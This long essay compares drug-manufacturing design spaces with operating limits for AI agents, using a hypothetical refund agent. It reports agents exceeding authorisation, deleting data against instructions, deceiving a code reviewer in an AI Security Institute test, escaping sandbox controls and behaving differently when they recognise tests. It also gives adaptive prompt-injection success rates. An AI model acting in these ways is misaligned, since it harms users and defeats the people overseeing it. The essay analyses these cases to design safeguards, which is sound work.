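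Some of the other problems were unrelated to scale. The company had based its proposed limits for some attributes on experience with other antibodies, and had to tighten them to match the batches used in clinical trials. It had also left out a test of the sugars attached to the antibody, which affect how strongly the antibody directs immune cells to kill target cells. The company argued that this killing did not contribute to the drug's efficacy, but it couldn't rule out a remaining risk and added the relevant sugar to its critical quality attributes.

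The drug itself was authorised throughout the European Union on 4 March 2013, according to EMA. The company described its process in the traditional way, without a design space, and could apply for one again later. It also applied lessons from the review to a later antibody, Gazyva. Similarly, if the evidence for an agent's envelope is too weak, an organisation can still use the agent with sign-off.

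### An inbox that outgrew its test

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about it. For weeks she had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested emails to archive or delete and waited for her decision. She then gave it her real inbox with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

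Yue attributed the failure to the size of the real inbox. When a session nears the limit on how much text the agent's language model can take in, the software replaces earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction. According to Yue, the summary omitted her instruction. Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) describes the same sequence, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop.

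Her explanation isn't certain, because she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and said she might have missed one. But a controlled experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, supports her account. They gave an agent a similar task and instruction in 100 sessions, each of which reached compaction at 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

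| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%). *The Missing Boundary* (2026) shows more clearly that the danger comes from losing the rule rather than from shortening the text. Agents never crossed their limits when the shortened text kept the rules, but did so in 87% of runs when it left them out.

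A test on a toy inbox can't reveal this problem, however long it lasts, because the inbox is too small to trigger compaction. The 100 clean sessions before compaction support a failure rate of at most 3%, but only for sessions that end before compaction. As with the large vessel, the larger inbox introduced an effect that was absent at small scale. A stress test that enlarged the inbox in steps could have found it.

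### Good scores with missing rules

Even tests long enough to trigger compaction can miss the damage it causes. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks, such as rebuilding a program from scratch, and varied how early the software compacted the session. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed.

The programming task came with three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no building on the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although both had instructions from the software to keep any constraints.

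Salle and colleagues suggest that scores hold up because the agent can reread its own files to see what it has built, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. They found a similar pattern in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries lost 6.2% of users' instructions about what to build but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The study shows that a score for finished work is a poor indicator of whether the agent still has its rules. It doesn't show that lost rules led to cheating, because the cheating in its runs began before the first compaction.

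The shop can use a better variable for its envelope. A limit on inbox size, such as 500 emails, depends on how long the emails are and which model reads them. The condition "no compaction since the agent last received its rules" would apply to any inbox and any model, much as a shear rate applies to any vessel.

Another option is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues built a program that collects a user's constraints and adds them to each summary. The program kept more than 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary methods, and models then chose the compliant answer to test questions 93 to 96% of the time. That still leaves too many failures for deletion, whereas a delete function that requires approval in code doesn't depend on what the model remembers.

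### Certificates from simulated work

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying an agent by simulation before it starts work. Their "Agent Operational Envelope" specifies the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, legal constraints and level of independence. Software generates test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved, one that passes 80 to 95% needs human review, and one that passes less than 80% can't be deployed. The certificate applies to one version of the agent's code, model and ontology, so a change to any of them cancels it.

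The test of the scenario generator used 1,800 scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. It measured how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered, and whether they could expose 25 faults deliberately put into agents.

| Information given to the scenario generator | Legal requirements covered | Faults caught when the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
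| Invented users and types of situation | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology gave clearly better coverage than invented users, but its small lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. It caught the fewest faults, though these differences were not significant and the order changed with other models. Tuan and Sanyal's standard requires 95% coverage. At 48%, an agent could pass every scenario while more than half of the legal requirements went untested.

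No agent in the study reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal describe the pass marks as illustrative and haven't compared them with the rate of incidents in real use, which would show whether a certificate predicts anything. The evidence also isn't independent. The same model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment, one author designed both the ontology and the legal checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the system.

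Tuan and Sanyal also report on a Vietnamese bank where an agent screened new customers without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulation check then flagged the setting. If the bank had seen only the 27 correct cases, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about 10%.

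### When the agent can recognise a test

An AI model may be able to tell that it is in a test and behave differently because of it, whereas a chemical process doesn't react to being studied. Tests in a small vessel may still give misleading results, but for physical reasons that a company can investigate.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises several findings from 2025 that suggested models can tell tests from real use. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%. Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks into tests and real use, and the models did much better than chance.

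Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and more varied material. They showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors.

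This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about being tested while working or act on it. Some evidence does connect recognition to behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely a model behaved by altering its internal signals that represent being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the ability to detect tests in a study of 37 open models, and includes a warning that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead.

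*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it is unaware.

A simple calculation shows what recognition could do to the shop's evidence. Suppose the agent handles n test requests without an error and recognises a share w of them as tests. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so those requests reveal nothing about real use. The rule of three then gives:

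highest failure rate still possible ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − w))

| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the agent recognises | Tests that count | Failure rate still possible in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 150 | 2% |
| All | 0 | Any rate |

More tests of the same kind help only if the agent fails to recognise some of them as tests. The worst case, in which the agent recognises every test and behaves better in it, is probably too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that overlooks an earlier refund on page 60 will probably do so in a test as well. The worst case matters more where the agent could choose to break a rule, for example to please an insistent customer. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

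### Running in the shadow

In shadow running, the agent works on real requests but software records its decisions instead of carrying them out. The manager still decides each request, preferably without seeing the agent's answer, and the shop compares their decisions.

Drug makers do something similar when they want to judge quality from measurements taken during production. For biological products, or when the method relies on a model, EMA's *Quality by design* normally calls for results from parallel testing on commercial-scale batches. If that testing isn't complete, the company can get approval based on conventional tests of the finished product, then switch to the new method after notifying the regulator or getting its approval. The shop could likewise keep sign-off until the comparison is complete.

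Shadow running would probably have exposed Yue's problem, because her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. If the delete function had only recorded the agent's choices, she would have found a list of hundreds of emails instead of losing them. Real requests also give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested than invented ones do. To preserve that advantage, the recorded payment should look normal to the agent, including when it later looks up the order.

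The method has gaps. If the agent would have asked a customer for a photograph, the customer never sends one, and the trial of that request ends there. A fraudster can't learn from payments that never arrive, so the shop doesn't see the fraudster's second and third attempts. The manager also makes mistakes, so somebody has to investigate the cases where the agent and the manager disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

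Rare requests take a long time to accumulate. If the shop gets 20 requests a day and one in 20 combines a new account with a courier's letter, it needs 300 days to collect 300 of them. The shop would still need simulated requests for the rarest cases, and it could use the real ones to check that the simulation gives similar error rates.

### Widening the region in stages

Staged release lets the agent take real actions, but at first only in a small part of its envelope. The shop might begin with 40-euro refunds to old accounts and add larger amounts later. This is closer to the verification that EMA and FDA describe, and their plan applies fairly directly.

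| Part of the verification plan | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Variables not yet checked at full scale | Refunds above 80 euros, more than 30 requests a day, correspondence above 20 pages |
| What could go wrong | The software compacts a long correspondence and loses a rule |
| Whether existing controls would catch it | The payment service stops an excessive amount, but not a payment to the wrong customer |
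| Additional controls | The manager reviews the first 300 refunds in each new part of the envelope before the money leaves |

Microsoft advises relaxing controls as an agent proves reliable, but doesn't specify how much evidence each step needs. A plan like this one sets that amount in advance. If all 300 refunds are correct, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate for that part is at most 1%. If several are wrong, the shop should correct them and also reconsider the boundary and the reasoning behind it.

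Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next, just as making batches at the target settings doesn't verify a design space far from those settings.

An agent that notices a manager checking every refund during the trial might also behave more carefully than it will once the checks stop. After the first 300 refunds, the shop could check only a random sample that the agent can't predict, and compare the sample's error rate with the rate under full review.

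## Do agents keep to the region, and what if its weak points are sought out?

The refund agent's envelope is of little use if the agent stays inside it only when software forces it to. Researchers have measured how often agents exceed what their users authorised. A harder problem, which drug manufacturers don't face with damp powder, is that a fraudster or the agent itself may look for the places where the envelope is weakest.

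### One run in five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions. The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, expanded these into 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. For each task, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions the instruction did not authorise.

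An agent oversteps if it takes any of the listed actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The test software left the unauthorised actions possible because the aim was to see whether agents restrain themselves. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort, using three kinds of agent software. They overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

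| Comparison | Lower rate of overstepping | Higher rate of overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 24 combinations | 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 26.6% (GLM 5.3, high effort) |
| Reasoning effort | 19.1% (high) | 19.3% (low) |
| Direct harm from the unauthorised action | 17.9% (harmful) | 20.8% (harmless) |
| Source of the pressure to overstep | 17.6% (malicious instructions) | 23.5% (ordinary circumstances) |
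| Questions to the user before finishing | 14.0% (asked) | 21.6% (did not ask) |

Chance could explain the difference between harmful and harmless actions. The ordinary circumstances included vague instructions, a tempting item next to the task, and a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A refund agent could therefore overstep its limits even if every customer were honest.

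Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations known to lead agents astray, which raises the rate, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. But they counted only the actions on their lists and stopped runs after about five minutes, so they would have missed other kinds of overstepping. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

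They did not test a remedy. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less, but those agents may have been more cautious anyway. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, unlike the people in the approval experiments. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, the first question came only after the first unauthorised action. An envelope that relies on the agent to notice the boundary and escalate would have failed in those runs.

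Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model and software. In 24.3% of cases, the agent overstepped at least once in the three runs. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. The same agent therefore seems to overstep repeatedly on particular tasks. Someone who finds such a weak point can probably exploit it again.

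### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

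Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused material it had left behind, so the ten runs are not independent failures.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct. The technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

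Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. The agents misused the internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, without ever breaking out of their isolated environment. They stayed inside the region that the software enforced, but that region was much larger than the one AISI intended.

### OpenAI shelves a model

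On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of keeping to its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

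These accounts don't include failure rates, so the case can't be compared with the 19.2%. But it does show that a newer model can be worse at staying within its task, even when its developer is trying to make it more independent. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the share of tasks completed and the rate of overstepping across their 24 combinations.

### Why an average may not bound the risk

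Together, these cases suggest an argument against treating an agent's envelope like a design space:

1. Variation in a factory doesn't aim at anything.
2. An agent pursuing a goal may favour the points where the rules are weakest.
3. An attacker can choose the agent's inputs.
4. A failure rate averaged over the region therefore doesn't bound the risk.

For example, suppose 80% of the refund agent's requests come from old accounts and contain only fixed form fields, 9% come from new accounts and contain only fixed fields, 10% come from old accounts and include outside text, and 1% come from new accounts and include outside text. With the invented error rates used earlier (2, 5, 6 and 40 per thousand, in that order), the agent makes about three wrong payments per thousand requests, well within the shop's limit of ten.

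A fraudster who always opens a new account and attaches a letter gets the rate of 40 instead. Testing each type of request separately would expose this problem, but the fraudster can also select within a type. If one letter in 10,000 fools the agent, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen letters has a 74% chance of including none of them, yet a fraudster who finds one may succeed with it every time.

### Does anything in a factory look for weak points?

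An average over many batches of tablets is a fair guide to the next batch, because nobody is looking for the combination of damp powder and press settings that will ruin a tablet.

Some people in drug making do pursue their own aims. A company chooses where in its design space to operate, and may move towards an edge because the yield is better there, as it would have been in Overgaard and colleagues' peptide reaction. A dishonest supplier could also dilute a powder with something cheaper that passes the factory's tests. A design space gives little protection against this, because the experiments behind it varied temperature and pressure and did not account for dishonest suppliers. Design spaces aren't meant to control people who pursue their own aims, but a refund agent meets such people in its ordinary work.

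### Do agents favour weak rules?

An agent can end up at a weak point just by continuing to try, without intending to evade the rules. If each improper route has a 1% chance of getting past the shop's checks, an agent that stops after one refusal gets through 1% of the time, while one that tries 50 independent routes gets through about 39%.

For example, a customer wants 500 euros back and the cap per refund is 200. An agent could satisfy the customer by paying 200, 200 and 100. Each payment is within the limit, and ordinary variation in refund amounts would hardly ever produce that sequence.

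AISI's account supports this premise. It describes an agent that kept looking for ways through a difficult task and tried deception as one of them. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI had tested for cheating did cheat.

The results from Zhang and colleagues support it less clearly. Agents stayed within their authority in about four runs out of five, although the unauthorised route was always open. Some of the overstepping probably came from agents reading an instruction too broadly rather than looking for a gap. One agent, asked to find a sales target in its workspace, searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file. It ran out of steps before completing the task.

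The premise therefore looks strongest for hard tasks in which the agent can try many routes. The agent can easily finish most refunds within the rules. The danger is greater with the few customers who demand something the rules forbid, so the shop should include many such cases in its tests.

### How often do planted instructions work?

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed prompt injections with ones an attacker can revise. They tested seven models in 1,024 tasks with injections that had mostly appeared on real websites. If an injection failed, a program examined what the agent had done, rewrote the text and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all.

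The unrevised injections worked in 0.5 to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When attackers revised them, the success rate was 31 to 95%. In 284 tasks, attackers eventually succeeded against all seven models.

The table compares three of these models with Anthropic's Opus models. The Opus results come from VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later Decoder report. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

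| Model and test | First attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, web tasks | 2.1% | 30.7% within 64 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, web tasks | 0.5% | 65.2% within 64 | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, web tasks | 0.6% | 95.4% within 64 | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
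| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, general test by Gray Swan | Not given | 2.0% within 15 | The Decoder |

A first-attempt rate can therefore be a very poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show that one model can be very safe in one setting and easy to redirect in another. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%. An attacker who can choose between an email, a web page and a screen will use whichever works best, so averaging the three would be misleading.

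This also changes how to read Zhang and colleagues' finding that ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious instructions, because their malicious instructions were fixed texts that nobody rewrote when they failed.

Chen and colleagues may overstate the threat to the shop, because their program could inspect the agent's whole run after each failure, while a fraudster usually sees only the reply and whether the money arrived. The shop can also block an account after a few suspicious letters, long before the sixty-fourth attempt.

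Test results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, are the best evidence against the premise. The Decoder reports that no attack on it worked in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Successful injections could become rare for agents built on the best models.

But a low rate can still add up, as *AgentCanary* (2026) warns. If 100 attackers each have an independent 2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. The shop also can't assume that any advanced model will do as well. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 runs, concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model robust to injection.

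A fraudster can also choose the agent's input without injection, by falsely saying that a parcel never arrived. A model that ignores every planted instruction may still accept the false claim, so the premise holds for the refund agent even if injection stops working.

### Make the worst permitted action tolerable

The argument shows that an average isn't enough where somebody can select the failures. It doesn't rule out an envelope whose worst case the shop can accept:

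worst loss = most the agent can lose in a day × days until somebody notices

The refund agent can pay out at most 4,000 euros a day. If the manager checks the accounts every evening, the shop can lose at most that much in wrong payments before she can intervene. If she checks once a week, it can lose up to 28,000 euros. Both limits hold whatever the agent's error rate, and whether it is careless, eager to please a customer, or under a fraudster's control.

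A lower cap would reduce the worst-case loss but could interrupt legitimate refunds. A cap of 1,200 euros a day would cut the possible loss by 70%, but 31 ordinary refunds of 40 euros would exceed it. To choose a cap it won't constantly have to override, the shop still needs data on normal days, as a drug maker needs data on normal batches.

The bound also depends on code the agent can't alter. AISI's lessons include tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It advises evaluators to assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. Bhushan recommends narrowing the agent's authority each time it hands work to another program.

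But code can have flaws. Bhushan also describes research tests at OpenAI in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and calls this a containment failure. The payment service that enforces the shop's cap should therefore run separately from the agent and give it no access to the settings. The agent would then have to break into another system to exceed the cap, rather than misuse a tool it already has.

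A third safeguard is to allow only actions that somebody can undo. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, asked to clean up, deleted every file it could see, including the only copy of a file of login credentials. With a backup out of the agent's reach, somebody could have restored the files in a few minutes. A shop can make refunds reversible too by issuing them as store credit that it can cancel.

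An action has to stay reversible until somebody notices the mistake. If store credit becomes spendable after a week and the manager reviews accounts once a month, a fraudster can have up to three weeks to spend it.

### Losses that a payment cap doesn't bound

Of the four kinds of action in Yan's experiment (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), a cap on refunds limits only the first.

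| Possible loss | Does a cap of 4,000 euros a day bound it? | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to fraudsters | Yes, for each day | Frequent checks of the accounts |
| Disclosure of a customer's address | No | Keeping addresses out of the agent's reach |
| Deletion of order records | No | Removing the delete function, or a separate backup |
| A false promise in the shop's name | No | Standard messages with no free text |
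| Refusal of refunds that the shop owes | No | A way for customers to reach the manager |
| Delays because fraudsters have used up the day's budget | No, the cap causes them | A separate budget for long-standing customers |

Disclosure is probably the most serious gap. The stalker who poses as a customer wants an address and gets it without any payment. The shop could limit the agent to 100 order lookups a day to reduce how many customers one day's leak could affect, but a single address may be enough to put someone in danger.

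The results from Chen and colleagues make this gap more worrying. Chen's team separated attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from attacks that had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Success when only the answer had to change | Success when the application had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |

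These figures suggest that an attacker may find it easier to influence what the refund agent writes than to make it pay. If so, the cap would protect the shop only against the harder attack. The figures don't measure leaks, though, because not every changed answer discloses data.

A rule about disclosure is also harder to write than a rule about money, where it is clear that 210 euros exceeds a limit of 200. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asked an agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human judge considered the extra details unauthorised, but the AI judge didn't.

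The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent less to disclose. For most refunds, the agent needs only the order number, the amount and the delivery status. The payment service can send the money to the original payment method without showing the agent an account number. If a customer says a parcel went to the wrong address, they can type the correct one into the form, and separate software can show the agent only whether it matches. The software should allow only a few tries per order, because a stalker could otherwise keep guessing.

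These changes bound the loss as a cap does, because even an agent fully controlled by an attacker can't reveal an address it never receives. Some complaints will still require personal details, for example when a customer explains that a former partner has moved out and is still collecting the parcels. The worst case for those complaints is not tolerable, so the manager should approve the reply before the agent sends it.

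## Who approves the region, and what ends the approval?

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for an envelope is good enough and its worst case tolerable. In drug manufacturing, a company proposes a region and a separate regulator decides whether to approve it. An agent's envelope rarely has an independent approver. Claude Code's users write their own standing rules, developers choose the default limits, and under most of the 2026 proposals the organisation that runs the agent approves its own envelope.

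### Who loses if the region is too wide?

Self-approval works best when the approver bears the losses. The shop pays for every refund to a fraudster, so it has good reason not to set the payment cap too high. But if the agent reveals a customer's address to a stalker, the customer suffers far more than the shop. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop saves money until customers complain.

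Every possible approver also has reasons to decide badly.

| Approver | What they know best | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | The shop's orders and customers | A wide envelope saves her time |
| An employee who doesn't handle refunds | The shop, but not the details of refunds | Answers to the same owner |
| The company that sells the agent | The model and its test results | Sells more if the agent needs less supervision |
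| An assessor whom the shop pays | Envelopes at other shops | Wants the shop to hire them again |
| A public regulator | Many applications, including failed ones | May refuse too much, because people blame it for accidents more than for delays |

### FDA's review of Gazyva

Gazyva, an antibody for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, had the first design space that FDA's biotechnology office approved in a licence application. Genentech, part of Roche, applied on 22 April 2013 to sell the drug, according to Lee and Miller's *Clinical Review* (2013), and FDA approved it on 1 November. QbD Works' *1st QbD Approval for Biologics* quotes FDA's review of the manufacturing process, in which the agency found the proposed design space acceptable. A few months before the approval, the company had withdrawn the design space for Perjeta in Europe.

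The reviewers did not accept all of Genentech's reasoning. The company had scored each impurity and variant of the antibody by multiplying a number for the harm it might do by a number for how uncertain that judgement was. A score above 13 made it a critical attribute. With invented scores of 7 for harm and 2 for uncertainty, the result is 14, which is critical, but lowering the harm score to 6 gives 12, which isn't.

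FDA suspected that some harm scores were too low because Genentech had relied heavily on clinical studies in which the variants were present only in very small amounts. Those studies could not have detected harm from larger amounts. The shop would make the same mistake if it called couriers' letters harmless because past requests had seldom included them.

This criticism didn't change the list of critical attributes, because the ones in question were critical for other reasons. FDA still asked that future changes to the control strategy account for the possible underestimates.

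As with other design spaces, Genentech could move within the region without notifying FDA. But FDA expected the company's quality system to include plans for using the region, such as procedures for controlling changes and updating batch records.

Genentech had also submitted a plan for managing the process after approval. The plan covered how the company would monitor critical and non-critical settings, which trends should prompt attention, and how the company would verify the region again when moving to a different part of it. The company can't change the control strategy without FDA's approval.

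QbD Works thinks this plan was key to the approval, and reports that regulators had rejected Perjeta's equivalent. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because FDA withheld the plan's details from its published review. FDA also withheld the size of the region, so outsiders can't tell how much freedom Genentech gained.

### What a separate approver adds and costs

FDA's reviewers judged data that the company had supplied, but they independently asked whether the data could have revealed a problem. A company with a product to launch may not ask that. A regulator can also compare an application with others it has seen, though neither advantage makes up for an experiment that the company never ran.

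Gazyva's approval took 193 days, though it covered the whole drug, and FDA had given the drug a special status for promising treatments. If the shop's manager had to review 20 refunds a day for that long, the total would be 3,860. The shop could afford these reviews at one euro each. The bigger difficulty is that the agent's supplier might replace the model before the approval arrived, so the approval would cover an agent the shop no longer used.

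Some independence is possible inside an organisation. Drug companies already have a quality unit that is separate from production. PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, has drafted a rule for AI in drug factories, *Annex 22*, that would also separate the people who test a model from those who build it. Under the draft, staff who have seen the test data should not help to train the model. If a company is too small for this, they should train it only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data. The draft would also require someone to approve the pass mark before testing starts.

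The shop could have one employee write the test requests and set the pass mark while another adjusts the agent's instructions. This would make it harder to tune the agent to its test, but both employees might still want fewer reviews. An outside assessor seems most worthwhile for the parts of the envelope where a mistake would mainly hurt customers, such as access to their addresses.

### Widening and narrowing a region

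Under EMA's 2017 answers, a company that later wants to add a variable to its design space or widen a range needs approval first, because either change is a major one (a "Type II variation").

Restricting a design space is also normally a Type II variation, so a company needs approval even to be more careful. This is because EMA expects a company to restrict its design space only after discovering that part of it gives unsatisfactory product, which casts doubt on the evidence for the rest. The shop should likewise stop using a bad part of its envelope at once, then find out why its tests missed the problem before it trusts the rest.

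Narrowing a range is less serious when nothing has gone wrong. EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* (2020) gives mock examples of the reports a company might have to make, including one about the size of the drug particles that go into a blender.

| Range studied | To narrow the range | To widen the range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 micrometres | Low-level notification | Approval beforehand |
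| 5 to 200 micrometres, with a fuller study of the effects | Low-level notification | Moderate-level notification |

A company that studied more gets a wider range and can extend it more easily, because regulators have less reason to expect a surprise. ICH presents these categories only as illustrations, and they vary between jurisdictions.

A region can also stop being valid even though its boundary hasn't moved. In its answers, EMA tells companies to consider whether a design space still applies when they change the manufacturing site. Changing a setting that the company had held constant can matter too. For an agent, such settings include the version of its language model.

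### Agreeing on a change in advance

European companies can avoid some full applications through a "post-approval change management protocol". In the protocol, the company describes a change it expects to make, and the regulator approves the protocol before the company makes the change. If the protocol covers an extension of the design space, the company can later submit the extension as a notification instead of a Type II variation.

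FDA has a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022. FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form in August 2025.

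Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, and expects to retrain it for a new type of scanner. It can include a retraining plan in its original submission to FDA. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can later retrain and release the software without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

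FDA recommends three parts, which the shop could adapt as follows.

| Part of the plan | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Description of the planned modifications | Move to the supplier's next model version, with the same tools, instructions and payment cap |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Run 1,000 new test requests of each type and accept at most four errors in each, then review the first 300 real refunds |
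| Assessment of their impact | The new version may believe forged letters more readily or lose rules in long correspondence, but the payment service will still enforce the cap |

Giving the agent a new tool would fall outside this plan, so the shop would need a new approval for it.

Most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use predetermined change control plans, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, citing *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026). FDA hasn't finished extending the plans to medical devices in general. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on this among the agency's priorities for 2026.

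These plans are the nearest existing case of advance approval for AI, but they cover changes to a product rather than the actions an envelope would cover. The shop needs both, because an envelope without a plan for updates would lapse with the next model version. A device maker also usually decides when to change its own software, while the shop may have no control over when a rented model changes.

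### What European law asks of the overseer

The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. A refund agent probably isn't one of them, but an agent that rejects job applicants could be.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

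None of this requires a person to approve every action, so bounded autonomy seems compatible with the article if the overseer can monitor the agent and intervene. But the stop requirement is demanding. Summer Yue could not stop her email agent from her phone. A refund agent that halts after promising refunds may leave customers unpaid, so its safe state would have to include a way for someone else to pay them.

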